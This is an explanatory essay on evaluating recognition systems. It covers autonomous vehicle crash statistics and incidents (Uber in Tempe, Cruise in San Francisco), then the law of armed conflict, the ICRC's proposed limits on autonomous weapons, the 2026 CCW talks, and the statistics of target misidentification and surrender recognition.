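Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the crash record of its cars on journeys with no human at the wheel with that of human drivers. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes in the areas where the cars operate.

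The Waymo cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, but the interval was wide (39% to 99%) because there were so few of these crashes.

An earlier comparison by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) explains that the comparison corrected the benchmark for vehicle type, road type and unreported human crashes. The last correction matters because Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but it isn't large enough to explain the result. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, a reduction of 80% shrinks to 70% without the correction.

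Insurance records support the same conclusion. Another study that Waymo took part in, with the insurer Swiss Re, examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers in the same areas. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims avoid some of the problems of police reports, but they cover only harm for which somebody tried to hold the car's owner liable.

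There is less evidence on deaths. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles without a driver. Even with no deaths, that would be less than the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo also kept changing its software over that distance.

### Why a crash rate doesn't measure the detector

The Waymo results are good evidence about a whole service: its vehicles, maps, speeds, routes, remote staff and choice of when not to drive. They don't give the recall of its pedestrian detector. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a vehicle hits people only after missing them:

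collisions = conflicts × share missed × share of misses that end in a collision

Suppose car A drives assertively and has 100 conflicts with pedestrians in a million miles, while car B drives slowly, keeps away from the kerb and has only 20. A's detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of its conflicts and B's in 5%, and for both cars one miss in ten ends in a collision. Both cars then hit 0.1 people per million miles, although B's detector misses five times the share of pedestrians. If B's owner moves the same detector to a faster car on busier streets, that car will hit people more often than B did.

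Comparing types of crash can narrow down the cause but not identify it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes of driverless and human-driven cars. The method needs no mileage data, so it can include every company that has to report its crashes to NHTSA, but it can't show whether a company has few crashes or many. If all crashes fall by 80% and pedestrian crashes by 92%, a pedestrian share of 10% drops to 4%. The share would also drop if pedestrian crashes stayed the same while every other kind became more common.

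Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched crashes of automated and human-driven cars and found that automated cars were less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. Poor recognition in low light could cause that, but so could differences in when the cars were on the road or other drivers running into them from behind. Investigators need recordings of what the system detected before each crash to choose between these explanations.

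### Tempe: detected but never recognised

Such recordings exist for the first death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions in its 2019 report.

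The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. Over the next four seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated her as stationary when it classified her as an unknown object, and sometimes expected her to continue along her lane when it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle. It therefore never used her steady movement across the road to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

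The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid braking for false alarms. The car struck Herzberg at about 63 km/h. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's maker, had installed. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

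Nearly every frame would have passed a test that checked only whether the sensors found an object. Requiring the label "pedestrian" would have failed every frame, but it would not have shown that the changing labels were so dangerous because of the resets in tracking. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and more images of people on crosswalks would not have revealed that gap.

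The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because of a phone. It also blamed Uber's weak safety management, including poor supervision of drivers. A validation argument that relied on an attentive human needed evidence that people can stay attentive while a car drives itself for hours.

### San Francisco: the person under the car

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

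Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software was designed to respond to side collisions by pulling over and clearing the lane. A side camera still showed the woman's legs, but the software didn't classify or track her as a person. The detector had tracked her while she was upright but lost her when she was on the ground and mostly hidden. Most test sets contain few examples of people in that position.

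The first impact may have been unavoidable, so a test that ended at contact would have been fairly lenient. The car then moved again and injured the woman further. Staying still would have been safer even if the system had not recognised her. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision.

Outsiders learned of the dragging only gradually. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, saying the company had not shown officials the full recording, and NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. Comparisons based on companies' own reports are reliable only if those reports are complete.

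### Investigations and recalls since 2025

Several newer cases involve the same trade-off between missing real obstacles and braking needlessly. In January 2025, NHTSA widened an investigation of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, after two fatal crashes into stationary vehicles at night. According to the agency, Ford had designed the system to ignore distant stationary objects when the car was traveling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, to avoid false detections at that range. The setting reduced false alarms but left less time to respond to a stopped car.

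Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. A driver would easily notice these thin objects, but they cover few pixels and return few laser points. Waymo issued another recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The violations alone don't show whether the software failed to recognise the bus's signals or recognised them and then moved off too soon.

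In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said its car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Based on its own model, the company claimed that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The encounter closely resembles the child test in FMVSS 127, where any contact counts as a failure. Even a perfect detector can't see through a parked car, so the remaining question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school.

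Needless braking is harder to count than collisions. NHTSA has been investigating false activations in Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints, some about trucks that came to a complete stop in a traffic lane with nothing ahead. The case was still open in November 2026, according to Land Line. Truck drivers have told regulators that shadows from bridges and guardrails on bends can trigger the brakes. A rate can't be calculated from the complaints, because most needless braking ends without a crash and few drivers report it to the government. Manufacturers would have to record every needless activation and the distance driven.

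## What the law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish

A car should brake for any person in its path, but an attacker who finds a person must also determine whether the law permits attacking them. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, which are the objects they may lawfully attack. The fullest statement of this rule, known as the rule of distinction, is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states.

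### Person or object, lawful target or not

A detector with the classes "person" and "vehicle" separates people from things. The law of armed conflict requires further distinctions within each class, often based on criteria that have little to do with appearance.

| | Attackers may target | Attackers must spare |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | An enemy soldier, awake or asleep; a civilian while firing a mortar | A farmer; a soldier who is surrendering; an army medic |
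| Objects | A tank; a farmhouse while soldiers fire from it | The same farmhouse after they have left; a bus full of commuters |

The law allows attacks on a sleeping soldier but not on one knocked unconscious by a blast, and an overhead camera might record the same image of both. A system can mistake a scarecrow for a person, or it can correctly detect a person and misjudge their legal status. Evidence that it rarely makes the first error doesn't show how often it makes the second, and the facts that decide legal status may not be visible in an image.

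### Rules for persons

Under Article 43 of the Protocol, members of a state's armed forces are combatants, except for medical personnel and chaplains. The enemy may attack combatants at any time, even when they are cooking or retreating. Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone who belongs to neither the armed forces nor a few related groups, such as organised militias and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. Status depends on membership rather than equipment or clothing, so a herdsman who carries a rifle to guard his animals is a civilian, and a soldier in jeans is a combatant.

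Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Whether an act counts as direct participation can depend on its motive. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a December 2025 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The civilian keeps their protection if the theft is for personal gain but loses it while taking part if the theft is meant to help the enemy, even though video of the two thefts could be identical.

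In a war within one country, the treaties give nobody combatant status. Lawyers instead ask whether a person belongs to an organised armed group, and they disagree about which members are lawful targets. The ICRC's 2009 guidance limits lawful targets to members whose continuing function is to fight, so the group's cook would remain a civilian. The United States regards membership of a hostile group as enough to make someone a lawful target.

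Combatants gain protection when they are hors de combat, or out of the fight. Article 41 covers anyone who is in enemy hands, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who can't defend themselves because of unconsciousness, wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat. Failing to notice an obvious surrender is therefore no defence. Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denial of quarter.

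### Rules for objects

An object is a military objective only if it passes both parts of the test in Article 52(2). It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian. The examples here are the ICRC's:

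| Basis of the contribution | Example | What the attacker mainly has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank, a military radar or a warship | What kind of object it is |
| Location | A hill | How its position affects the fighting |
| Use | A hotel that temporarily houses troops | Who is using it now |
| Purpose | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | What the enemy intends |

An object recogniser can help most with the first row, but even there an object can fail the second part of the test. A tank displayed as a war memorial, or one that burnt out last week, still has the shape of a tank, but destroying it would usually gain the attacker nothing.

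States also disagree about the first part of the test. The United States considers it met by objects that economically sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that fund the war, while the ICRC considers their link to the fighting too remote.

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. According to the ICRC, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon against a type of troop carrier breaks this rule if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the commander does not know what else could trigger it.

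### Verification and doubt

Article 57(2)(a) requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a unit under fire doesn't have to check as much as a headquarters with a week of drone footage. If it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective, Article 57(2)(b) requires the attackers to cancel or suspend the attack.

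If attackers still doubt whether a person is a civilian after checking, Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires them to presume that the person is. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, when there is doubt about whether they are contributing to military action. This second presumption doesn't apply to a military radar. The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption for persons applies only where substantial doubt remains and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect their troops.

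More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not. Customary law still binds them. It develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it includes the basic rule of distinction. Whether it also includes the presumptions is less clear. The ICRC's position paper attributes the presumptions to the Protocol and describes a more open test for cases of doubt, in which attackers assess whether there are sufficient indicators to justify an attack.

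On the last day of expert talks about autonomous weapons in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that the obligations in the text applied to each state only to the extent of its existing duties, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The delegate also said that Türkiye's agreement to the text did not mean it accepted the wording as settled customary law.

The American position has moved closer to Articles 50(1) and 52(3) of the Protocol. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, as first issued in 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023, the department revised it to tell commanders that they must presume persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The United States is still not a party to the Protocol, and the department can change its manual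 without anyone else's consent.

### When status changes after activation

A soldier who fires a rifle normally aims at a particular person, but the user of an autonomous weapon activates it without knowing who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The weapon applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of vehicle.

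The ICRC's case for new limits rests on this gap between activation and strike. It argues that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they have no further part in choosing targets once the weapon is active. It therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, although it acknowledges that lawyers disagree. Before activating the weapon, the user must be satisfied that anything that might trigger it, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops, will be a lawful target when struck, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. This is realistic only if the legal status of the possible targets is likely to stay the same.

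A person's status can change within seconds. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France, for example, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get medical help. The ICRC adds that using weapons in swarms, or otherwise on a large scale, could amount to denial of quarter if the weapons can't recognise surrendering or wounded soldiers.

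For objects, the ICRC gives the example of utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. An autonomous weapon designed to strike them could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Better recognition of the truck wouldn't solve this. Suppose that five of every hundred trucks of one model in a district are carrying soldiers at any moment, and that the weapon is equally likely to encounter any of the trucks. Even if it recognised the model perfectly, 95 of every 100 trucks it struck would be carrying no soldiers. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds the case of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and returns to civilian service before the strike.

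The ICRC concludes that states should agree on a treaty that bans autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of a person or whose target profile represents a person, and restricts all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It also wants these remaining weapons used only where there are no civilians, with limits on how long, how widely and how often they can strike, and with human supervision wherever feasible. It points out that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons roughly this way, against missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present.

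The argument about objects is convincing, because a truck's appearance doesn't reveal who will be in it an hour later. The argument about people relies more on a judgement about likely circumstances. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. That doesn't show that every such use would be unlawful, and the ICRC presents its proposed ban as an addition to existing law.

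### The case for relying on existing law

Opponents of new limits accept that distinction applies to autonomous weapons but argue that the present rules are enough. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records several of their positions. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for more restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The American delegate called for more work on how existing rules apply, which would clarify the law without necessarily adding to it, and did not mention the civilian presumptions. India warned against stigmatising new technology.

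Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, argued in 2013 that a weapon unable to recognise civilians can still be lawful where there are none, such as in a remote desert or on the high seas far from shipping routes. On this view, commanders can achieve distinction by choosing where and when to use the weapon, even if the weapon itself contributes little. The ICRC accepts part of this reasoning, since it also relies on keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians.

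Even where there are no civilians, an autonomous weapon may fail to recognise soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. Defenders of existing law can reply that older weapons can't recognise them either. An artillery shell that takes 30 seconds to arrive may kill a soldier who raised his hands after the gun fired, but the gunners haven't broken the law if they had no reason to expect a surrender. An autonomous weapon that is active for 30 seconds over one defended trench seems little different. One that searches a district for six hours is much harder to defend, because its user should expect some of the people it finds to be wounded or trying to surrender.

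The strength of the ICRC's argument therefore depends heavily on how long the weapon is active and how large an area it covers. Limits on time and area would deal with much of the problem without a complete ban on targeting people. But the ICRC has other reasons for a complete ban. It thinks such weapons, once developed, could spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary, and a weapon that fires at a type of person could hardly meet that standard.

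Supporters also claim that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia's delegate said they have big advantages under humanitarian law but, according to the transcript, gave no evidence. The claim requires more than precise strikes, because a missile that always hits the truck its software selects will kill the people inside even when the software selects the wrong truck. A useful comparison would count civilian harm from autonomous and human-controlled weapons used for the same task in similar surroundings.

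Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons to minimise civilian harm. The ICRC cites this duty to argue that a commander may have to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike. By the same reasoning, a commander could have to choose an autonomous weapon if it were expected to harm fewer civilians than any feasible alternative.

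### People inside vehicles

The ICRC's proposal would allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank or an armoured personnel carrier, because both are military objectives by nature. It would forbid the weapon to attack a soldier on foot, even though a strike on a full personnel carrier might kill ten soldiers.

The ICRC's argument about changing status explains part of this difference. An enemy personnel carrier will probably still be a lawful target an hour after someone activates the weapon, and the soldiers riding in it are normally lawful targets too. But they can become hors de combat without changing the vehicle's outline, for instance if they are all badly wounded or have opened the hatches to surrender. Some armies also use armoured ambulances built on the same hull as a troop carrier, so a target profile based on hull shape would match them even though medical vehicles have special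 protection from attack. Restricting weapons to objects that are military by nature therefore reduces mistakes about vehicles more than mistakes about the people inside.

The line between targeting people and targeting vehicles is harder to defend on ethical grounds. If it is wrong for a machine to select people to kill, the objection would seem to apply to a tank's crew as much as to the infantry beside it. The ICRC responds by limiting its proposed ban to weapons designed or used to target people "directly". It cites as a precedent the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, which bans mines designed for a person to set off but not mines designed for vehicles, although those also kill the people on board.

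The exact wording will matter for smaller objects. The ICRC counts enemy weapons as military by nature, so a soldier's rifle would qualify. A designer could set the target profile to "rifle" and claim that the system attacks only objects, although every strike on a rifle in use would hit the person holding it. The ICRC's draft would probably prevent this, because it also covers any weapon whose profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to the back is less clear. The gun is military by nature but the truck is not, and the draft doesn't specify which determines the status of the whole.

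### The talks in 2026

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument by consensus, and left open whether it would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, in a session that ran into the early hours of the next day, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The United Nations disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

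Hours before the adoption, the chair explained for the record how the group understood its description of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the United Nations transcript. The description depends on a system's capabilities rather than its intended purpose. It includes a system that receives a category of targets and itself selects which objects in that category to attack. Someone who programs a weapon to find any tank in a valley has given it a category, however accurately it recognises tanks. A formation that the attacking personnel have themselves identified counts instead as a "specific group of targets".

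The final report contains less than many delegations wanted. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, included the limit to objects that are military by nature. By July 2026 the draft report no longer contained that limit, and it did not ban targeting people. In August the ICRC asked the group to add both, but neither appears in the chair's summary of the adopted elements from the following week. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the loss of measures to protect victims of war and of practical guidance on human control. The final report requires human judgement and control and contains measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, but it creates no new legal obligations.

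The report then went to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

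The conference ended in a compromise shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. Anews reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which 163 states had approved in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

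The parties to the CCW work by consensus, so a single determined opponent can block an agreement despite that majority. The ICRC's two limits on targets can enter a CCW protocol only if neither Russia nor the United States blocks them.

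## Turning legal status into errors that can be measured

To count a detector's errors, testers need the right answer for every image. They can usually tell by looking whether a box contains a person, but the image often doesn't show whether an attacker may lawfully strike that person, and lawyers who know all the facts may still disagree. Testing can therefore support a claim about distinction only as far as the claim depends on what a sensor records.

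### From visible features to legal status

The table starts with what an image shows most directly and ends with what the law of armed conflict requires attackers to know.

| What the system reports | Who could supply the right answer | What a test score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A person is present | Anyone with a clear image, or the people who staged the scene | How often the system finds people in similar scenes |
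| Type of object, such as tank, lorry or ambulance | A trained analyst, or testers who parked known vehicles there | How often it names those types correctly in similar scenes |
| Equipment carried, such as a rifle or a shovel | Testers who handed out the equipment; analysts only if the image is sharp | How often it recognises the equipment, but not why the person has it |
| Behaviour, such as raising both hands | Annotators for the movement; only the person concerned for the intention | How often it recognises the movement |
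| Legal status | Lawyers with information from outside the image, such as membership records | How often it agrees with those lawyers on similar cases |

Scores for people, vehicles and equipment mean the same as in any other recognition test, but a score for behaviour measures only how well the system recognises the movement, not the intent behind it. A soldier with both arms raised may be surrendering, signalling to a comrade or climbing out of a trench, and annotators who watch the clip may have to guess which.

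Legal status also depends on intent and causality. The ICRC argues that nobody can reduce assessments of intent and causality to numerical values and code them into a target profile. In *Targeting people* (2019), the British group Article 36 similarly argues that detecting a firearm doesn't make the person holding it a valid target, even if the system also has data on their clothing, gestures, height and location.

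That is most convincing for civil wars, where fighters and armed civilians may dress alike. Soldiers in a war between states usually wear uniforms, and a uniformed rifleman in a front-line trench is very probably a lawful target unless he is wounded or surrendering. But the uniform is only evidence of his status, since medics and chaplains wear uniforms too.

### What a "combatant" label records

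In psychological testing, construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. The same question applies to a detector with a class called "combatant". Membership of an armed force isn't visible in a photograph, so the label records what an annotator concluded from clothes, weapons, age and surroundings.

Suppose annotators label all 1,000 armed men in a collection as combatants, but 300 of them are herdsmen and shop guards. A detector that also labels all 1,000 as combatants will score 100% but be wrong about 300 people. Testing on held-out images can't expose the mistake, because the same annotators labelled them by the same rule. A second annotator who follows that rule won't notice it either.

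An example from the group Article 36 is "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men who show characteristics associated with terrorist activity but whose identities the attackers don't know. People still make these decisions. Critics object that the characteristics don't match the legal categories and that using them puts civilian men of "military age" at particular risk. A detector trained on such decisions would probably learn to treat age and sex as signs of a combatant, and doing so would raise its test score.

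Labels can also differ because the law is in dispute. Lawyers who disagree about the status of an armed group's cook, for example, would label the same image differently, so developers would have to choose a legal position before they could measure accuracy.

Testers can get more certain labels by staging scenes with actors, because they know who is playing a soldier. But the detector's score then depends on how the organisers dressed the actors. Records of captured fighters provide real cases, but they leave out fighters who escaped or were never identified.

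Joshua Hughes, a legal scholar who examined deep learning for target recognition, warns that these algorithms can appear to work as intended when they don't. He concludes that armed forces could use them lawfully only in very narrow circumstances. Developers can avoid one source of false confidence by naming classes after visible things, such as "person carrying a long gun". Testers can check whether such a label is correct, and the operator can see from the name that somebody still has to make the legal judgement.

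### Four ways to strike the wrong target

An autonomous weapon can recognise objects accurately and still strike the wrong ones. According to the ICRC, its performance depends on a target profile that fits the legal definition of a military objective, a sensor that accurately detects the necessary information, software or another trigger that responds correctly, and an accurate strike.

| Stage | Example of a failure | Evidence that could reveal it |
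|---|---|---|
| Target profile | The profile is "heat from a vehicle engine", which also fits a family car | A study of everything in the area that fits the profile |
| Sensor | Dust hides the red cross on an ambulance | Sensor trials in the expected conditions |
| Software | The image is clear, but the classifier takes a bus for a troop carrier | Held-out accuracy and tests on new scenes |
| Strike | The weapon selects a tank and hits the house beside it | Firing trials |

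Held-out accuracy measures only the software stage. The test images may include some sensor faults, but the score does not show whether the profile fits the law or whether the munition hits what the software selected.

In *Target profiles* (2019), Article 36 uses landmines to explain how a target profile can differ from the targets its designers intended. An anti-personnel mine may explode when anything heavier than about 10 kg presses on it. An enemy soldier fits that profile, and so does a child or a goat. If the mine kills a child, its sensor and trigger have still worked as designed. Designers can narrow a profile, but the weapon may then miss some intended targets because their sensor readings vary. A cruder profile may require stricter control over where people use the weapon.

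A calculation with invented figures shows how little a better classifier may help. Suppose the sensor gives an accurate reading in 98% of strikes, and the software is then right 97% of the time that the object fits the profile. Of the objects that fit, 70% are lawful targets, and the weapon hits the object it selected 95% of the time. The share of strikes in which everything goes right is:

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 63%

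A perfect classifier would raise this figure to 65%. With the original classifier, improving the profile so that 90% of the objects that fit it are lawful targets would raise the figure to 81%.

Soldiers can compensate for some failures if they know about them. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about a United Nations research report, gives the example of a camera that mistakes trees for civilians. If this happens in testing, soldiers will know to look for it in battle. They won't have that warning for an error that never appeared in testing, such as an infrared sensor's software interpreting the heat of several radiators as people.

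### Fifty trucks among 10,000 vehicles

Even for a plainly visible class, a detector with good test results can produce mostly wrong alerts when its targets are rare. Suppose a drone surveys a district with 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military trucks. Its detector finds 95% of the military trucks and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles:

correct alerts = 50 × 95% = 47.5

wrong alerts = 9,950 × 1% = 99.5

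precision = 47.5 / (47.5 + 99.5) ≈ 32%

On a balanced test set of 5,000 military trucks and 5,000 other vehicles, the same detector would give 4,750 correct alerts and 50 wrong ones, for a precision of 99%. Its recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases. Balancing the test set makes sense because a random sample of traffic would contain hardly any military trucks, but developers can't then use the precision measured on that set to predict precision in the district.

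Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, apply the same mathematics to a different task, checking whether images and recordings are authentic. They use the likelihood ratio, which is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. For the truck detector, it is 95:

odds after an alert = odds before × 95 = (50 / 9,950) × 95 ≈ 0.48

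Odds of 0.48 to 1 correspond to a probability of 32%, as before. An alert makes it far more likely that the vehicle is a military truck, but the starting probability is so low that it probably still isn't one.

Precision can also change during an operation. If all but five of the military trucks leave the district, the detector will still give about 100 wrong alerts but only about five correct ones, so precision drops below 5%.

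For the detector to reach 95% precision with all 50 trucks present, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4,000. By the zero-failure bound, showing this would require testing the detector on about 12,000 independent civilian vehicles, drawn at random from similar traffic, without a false alarm.

A person who checks the alerts can remove many of the wrong ones. If that person rejects 90% of the wrong alerts and 5% of the correct ones, about 45 correct and 10 wrong alerts remain, and precision rises to 82%. This assumes the person's judgement doesn't depend on the machine's. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) names automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as one reason human supervision isn't a complete solution.

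When an autonomous weapon uses the detector, nobody checks the alerts, and each one can lead to a strike. Even a correct alert shows only that the vehicle is a military truck. If five of the 47 correct alerts are for army ambulances, only 42 of the 147 alerts, or 29%, are for lawful targets.

### Can a machine recognise surrender?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that people could ethically use an autonomous weapon that can't reliably recognise surrender if the target has only a short time to surrender between launch and impact. He expected weapons that operate for longer to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably. The ICRC cites him to support its view that weapons with generalised target profiles can't reliably interpret ambiguous gestures.

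Testers could measure part of a system's ability to recognise surrender by filming actors who drop their weapons and raise their hands at different distances and in different light. If the system recognised all of 300 independent staged surrenders, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of surrenders in such scenes. They would still not know how it responds to real surrenders, such as one by a soldier who waves a shirt from behind a wall or can lift only one arm.

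Suppose 20 of 1,000 soldiers in view are surrendering. If the system recognises 90% of surrenders, it will treat two of those 20 as targets. Designers could lower the threshold so that the weapon holds fire at the slightest sign of surrender. The system might then recognise 99% of surrenders but also spare several hundred soldiers who are still fighting, which commanders may refuse to accept. Some soldiers may also pretend to surrender to attack, although the law forbids it.

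If states agreed on a surrender signal that machines can read, a wounded soldier might be unable to give it, and the weapon might then attack someone the law already protects. The group Article 36 similarly warns that when armed forces clear an area for an autonomous weapon, people who remain there may have to show that they aren't targets, although the law requires the attacker to establish that they are.

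A person's legal status can depend on facts about the attacker. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood imagine tanks meeting a platoon in the desert. The platoon has only rifles and no radio, so it can't harm the tanks or call for help. They argue that the riflemen can therefore count as hors de combat, although they are healthy, armed and haven't surrendered. If foot soldiers accompany the tanks, the riflemen can harm them, so the riflemen are lawful targets. A camera on the leading tank could record the same image of the platoon in both cases.

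On this view, testers couldn't reuse one weapon's hors de combat labels for another weapon with different capabilities, and Umbrello and Wood expect each autonomous weapon to need its own standard. Their reading of the law is unusually broad. They acknowledge that armies often attack soldiers who have no defence, and that others may reasonably disagree about the tank example. They make a narrower and stronger point that whether soldiers are in an enemy's power depends on both sides, so an image of one side may not be enough to decide it.

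### How few errors are few enough?

The law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites the test that appeal judges used in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader. They asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, in the circumstances and on the information available, that the object was contributing effectively to military action.

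Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva agree that the standard is reasonableness but propose figures for applying it. They would require a 95% probability that a recording or image is authentic before a commander acts on it to attack in a populated area, 85% for an attack in an uninhabited area, and 70% for reversible measures without physical force. These figures concern forged media rather than misidentified targets. If commanders applied the 95% figure to identification, about 50 of every 1,000 attacks made exactly at that threshold would be aimed at the wrong object. A fixed figure also does not account for whether another minute of observation could have settled the doubt.

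Others would compare machines with soldiers. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist whom Umbrello and Wood cite, and others have argued that computer vision and better surveillance could give machines a firmer basis for selecting targets than human operators have. If a machine made half as many fatal mistakes as soldiers in the same situation, more people would be killed by mistake if soldiers kept making the decision.

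A fair comparison would give soldiers and the machine the same task, information and time. If soldiers misidentify 2% of targets and the machine 1%, testers need about 2,300 independent decisions from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even when error rates are equal, the risks can differ, because soldiers' mistakes vary with the person and the moment, while every copy of a program can make the same mistake on the same day. The ICRC also says that vision systems don't understand context and so make mistakes that a person never would.

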